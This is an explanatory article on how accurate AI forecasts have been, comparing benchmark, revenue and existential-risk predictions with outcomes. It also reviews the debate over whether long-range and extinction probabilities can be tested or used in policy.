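| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
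| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right, which was a little generous. Epoch later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the two benchmark forecasts that missed by the most percentage points, for Cybench and OSWorld, were both too low. The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath also combines two opposite errors. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from afterwards was about 10% too high.

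The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, partly because the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought the corrected figure to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87% of those for SWE-bench Verified.

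Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no valid answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

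Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, and despite her high rank, her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low by almost half.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* cautions that the crowd's roughly accurate benchmark forecasts do not mean its median date of 2030 for human-level AI is on track. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark results just as well as those who expected it sooner, so the scores cannot show which group is right about the date.

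### Forecasts for 2026

AI progress overtook several forecasts for 2026 well before the year ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes one set, from a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The forecasts concerned software tasks, which the testing organisation METR rates by how long a human expert would need to complete them. In April and May, the panel predicted the length of the longest tasks that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

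Todd (2026) collects more such cases in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 Todd, a member of the same panel, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion in July. In an earlier survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat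 better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Dillon's trap applies to these results. A year-end forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. A review in October will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates even if forecasters made equal numbers of both. This could explain the modest revenue miss, but it cannot explain FrontierMath, where the best score passed Todd's forecast a full year early, or the mathematical result, which, if confirmed, came almost three decades ahead of the median forecast.

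A complete list of predictions made in advance is less open to the problem. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten tasks that Cotra listed in January. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks within the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. By mid-August, AI had solved the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad and beaten a Pokémon game, both from the likelier group. Of the less likely tasks, she counted only a publishable mathematics paper as achieved, and only in spirit. Nobody had documented an AI system organising a wedding. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead of her expectations. She judged the outcomes herself, with help from AI models, and noted that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

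Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described an extremely fast path to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

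## What short-range records say about long-range AI questions

Most of these forecasts covered no more than a year or two. Questions about when AGI will arrive, or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, can take decades to resolve, and hardly any resolved AI questions resemble them. In 2023, Grilo listed the Community Prediction's Brier scores by how long before resolution the crowd had made its forecast.

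| Time before resolution | All questions | Brier score | AI category | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | – | – |

Only 13 AI questions had a forecast from a year before resolution, and only one had a forecast from three years before. At one year, the Community Prediction did slightly worse than a constant 50%, while the older Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same questions. On the three-year question, the Community Prediction was about 54 percentage points from the outcome and the Metaculus Prediction about 8, so the platform's apparent accuracy at that range would depend on which aggregate was used. All questions that opened after Grilo's count opened less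 than four years ago. Prieto found no loss of accuracy with longer waits, but those waits were mostly two years or less.

### Why distant questions can score better

PredictionBook, a forecasting site for hobbyists that launched in 2008, has more long forecasts. Dillon extracted 47,548 predictions from it, including 1,369 made more than five years before resolution. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts of under a year and 0.140 for those beyond five years. At face value, the site's users were more accurate on the longer forecasts.

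A likelier explanation is that the long questions were easier. If 40% of short questions resolve Yes but only 15% of long ones do, always forecasting each group's base rate gives a Brier score of 0.24 on the short questions and 0.13 on the long ones. Grilo found a weak tendency for Metaculus questions with longer lifespans to resolve Yes less often.

Dillon also calculated the score each group of forecasts would have earned if perfectly calibrated, which depends only on how confident the forecasts were. That score fell from 0.138 for the shortest forecasts to 0.118 for the longest. The actual scores were worse by 0.024 for the shortest and 0.022 for the longest, so nearly all of the improvement came from more confident forecasts. Confidence can reflect knowledge, but on the long questions it mostly meant giving low probabilities to events that seldom happen. Even so, users overestimated how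 often events would happen, and this bias grew with longer horizons.

Open questions can distort a record in the other direction. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, each asks whether some event will happen within ten years. The crowd gives each event a 40% chance, which is well calibrated because 40 of them will happen, spread evenly over the decade. After four years, 16 questions have resolved, all of them Yes because every No has to wait for the deadline. The crowd's Brier score is 0.36 on those 16 questions and will be 0.24 on all 100. A crowd that gave every event a 90% chance would score 0.01 after four years and 0.49 at the end.

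Dillon's remedy for AI questions, counting open questions as well as resolved ones, would work here. A forecaster who spreads a 40% chance evenly over ten years gives a 16% chance to the first four years, and after four years anyone can check that figure against all 100 questions.

### Lessons from older forecasts

Researchers can study long-range forecasts made decades ago without waiting for them to come due. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Others were precise but hard to check. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed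 a million inhabitants by 2000, researchers found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000.

The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and most exercises had no baseline, such as a simple trend line, for judging how hard the predictions were. Often nobody had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Few studies could show why one method had done better than another. Muehlhauser questioned how closely the old exercises resembled the forecasts a funder makes today, which involve different questions and better-trained forecasters.

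Philip Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but it provides little evidence about long horizons. Most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, covered one to six months. His earlier study of political experts included questions about the next 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005. In Tetlock's summary, the experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, but Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed on first hearing this. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper, adds that the experts remained significantly better than chance. That is mildly encouraging for five-year forecasts about AI, though politics may change more slowly than AI does.

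### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test of whether short-run accuracy bears on long-run views began in 2022. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes concerned AI's abilities, and both the superforecasters and the experts had thought them unlikely.

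| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models improved faster than expected, and this affected all four results, so they are not independent. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

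Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not simply slow to expect technological change. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

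Predicting no change by default is much riskier over longer periods. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, "no" is right 99% of the time over one month but only 30% of the time over ten years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) warns that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. A record on short-range questions cannot show whether a forecaster would adjust for the longer period.

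The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, including AI risk. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant. This undercuts claims that the more accurate forecasters in this tournament were either more or less worried than the rest.

With 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who looks accurate, so this result does not show that skill is irrelevant. Suppose every question is a coin flip, and one forecaster always says 50% while another is always 10 points off, saying 40% or 60%. The worse forecaster still gets the better Brier score about 31% of the time over 38 questions, and about 14% over 100. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) used a mathematical model of tournaments and likewise found that 100 questions are too few to reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy.

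This kind of noise also makes correlations harder to detect. If true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with views on risk, but luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in measured accuracy, the correlation between measured accuracy and views on risk would be only 0.15. A study of 169 people would miss it about half the time.

The correlation between forecasting skill and estimated risk also doesn't show whether skilled forecasters are more accurate about 2100, because nobody yet knows which estimates are right. If the right answer lies in the middle of the range of estimates, skilled forecasters could cluster around it while unskilled ones scattered evenly on both sides, and the correlation would still be zero.

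More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If the answer is No, the superforecasters will have given the outcome 99% and the experts 91%, so the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1. Someone who had thought the two groups equally credible should then put the chance that the superforecasters had the better forecast at 52%. If the answer is Yes, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. It would take about 26 independent questions like this one, all resolving No, to favour the superforecasters as strongly as a single Yes would favour the experts.

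### Should policy rely on extinction probabilities?

Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to check, because nobody would be alive to record that extinction had happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on these estimates. They say a government must justify restricting what people may do, and they don't think the estimates are an adequate justification.

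Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because the physics is well understood, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasts of AI extinction therefore rely on personal judgment, and informed people disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

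Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whose judgment to trust. An excellent record of forecasting elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Rare events also make it harder to tell which forecaster is better. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster by log score, and about a trillion by Brier score.

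Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the record would favour a rival who had said one in a million by about 20 to 1. So overestimates of rare events are detectable in principle. The objection about dissimilar events is harder to answer, because even a good record on 300 rare events might be no evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

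Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities communicate better than words such as "negligible", and that people who are consistently surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they say AI is hype. She also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They give no probability for this claim, and it is just as hard to check.

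In one of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. The inconsistency partly supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely". But consistent numbers can still be wrong, and her argument about AI progress supports trust in forecasts of capabilities more than in forecasts of extinction.

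Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) had already answered the more general claim that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. Karnofsky commissioned a review of predictions in the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, most of them looking at least 30 years ahead. With ambiguous cases excluded, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive because many of the predictions were not obvious, such as his 1964 forecast that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014.

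These hit rates have most of the defects on Muehlhauser's list. The writers gave no probabilities, most of the predictions had no clear date, and Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good result. Some successes were also easy, such as Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel. The review is a fair answer to the claim that long-range prediction is hopeless, but it doesn't help readers choose between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for such small probabilities.

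### Testing distant forecasts sooner

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, because skill at predicting earlier milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, recommends supporting tournaments on such intermediate steps. Choosing steps that matter is difficult. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two agreed with that estimate, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought policymakers could learn very little from such a measure.

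Scores on milestone questions can also fail to reflect what forecasters disagree about. Suppose two people both see a 50% chance that an advanced AI system will be built by 2035. One thinks the system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, the other 2%, and neither sees any risk without it. Their overall estimates of the risk are 10% and 1%, but they will get the same score on the milestone whatever happens. To distinguish them by track record, someone has to find a nearer-term event on which their forecasts differ.

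The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such events with a method it calls conditional trees. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly experts, to develop nearer-term questions whose answers would be informative about long-run AI risk. This looks more promising than adding benchmark questions, but it works only if people can say in advance what would change their minds.

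Success on technical milestones may not carry over to other subjects either. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with strong records on AI earned them largely by extending trends in capabilities, while politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI will go. In Nardo's example, Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

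Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. A forecaster who expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth does best by giving their own best estimate of it. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament used it for long-range questions, where its assumptions are weaker. The method can reward effort, but it cannot expose an error that all the forecasters share. Someone who privately believes 10% but expects the others to say 1% does best by answering 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians give future participants an obvious number to copy.

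AI systems now roughly match top humans on short questions, which makes other tests possible. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Scott Alexander, 2026) proposes measuring how their success "decays" on less traditional questions, such as conditional ones. An example is how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now preparing a new benchmark.

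Causal questions are harder, because a bad economy might cause both the Democratic victory and the crash. The institute is testing these with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see the effect of that decision directly. They could also measure how forecasting accuracy decays over time by asking about turn 20 and turn 200 from the same saved game. The results would be cleaner than real-world data, but the rules of a game stay fixed, whereas people forecasting AI have to allow for inventions that change what is possible.

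Alexander's third test is whether AI can forecast AI progress. He calls AI progress an anomaly because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail on it. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one. One surprise at 5% would prove little, but Alexander reports underestimates every year. This suggests that forecasting skill can decline when the subject changes, as well as when forecasts look further ahead. A long-range test on politics or a game would therefore not settle how far to trust the same forecaster on AI.

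When the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine whether the people who did well on the first 38 questions also forecast well five to eight years ahead, and whether the best medium-range forecasters hold different views on existential risk.
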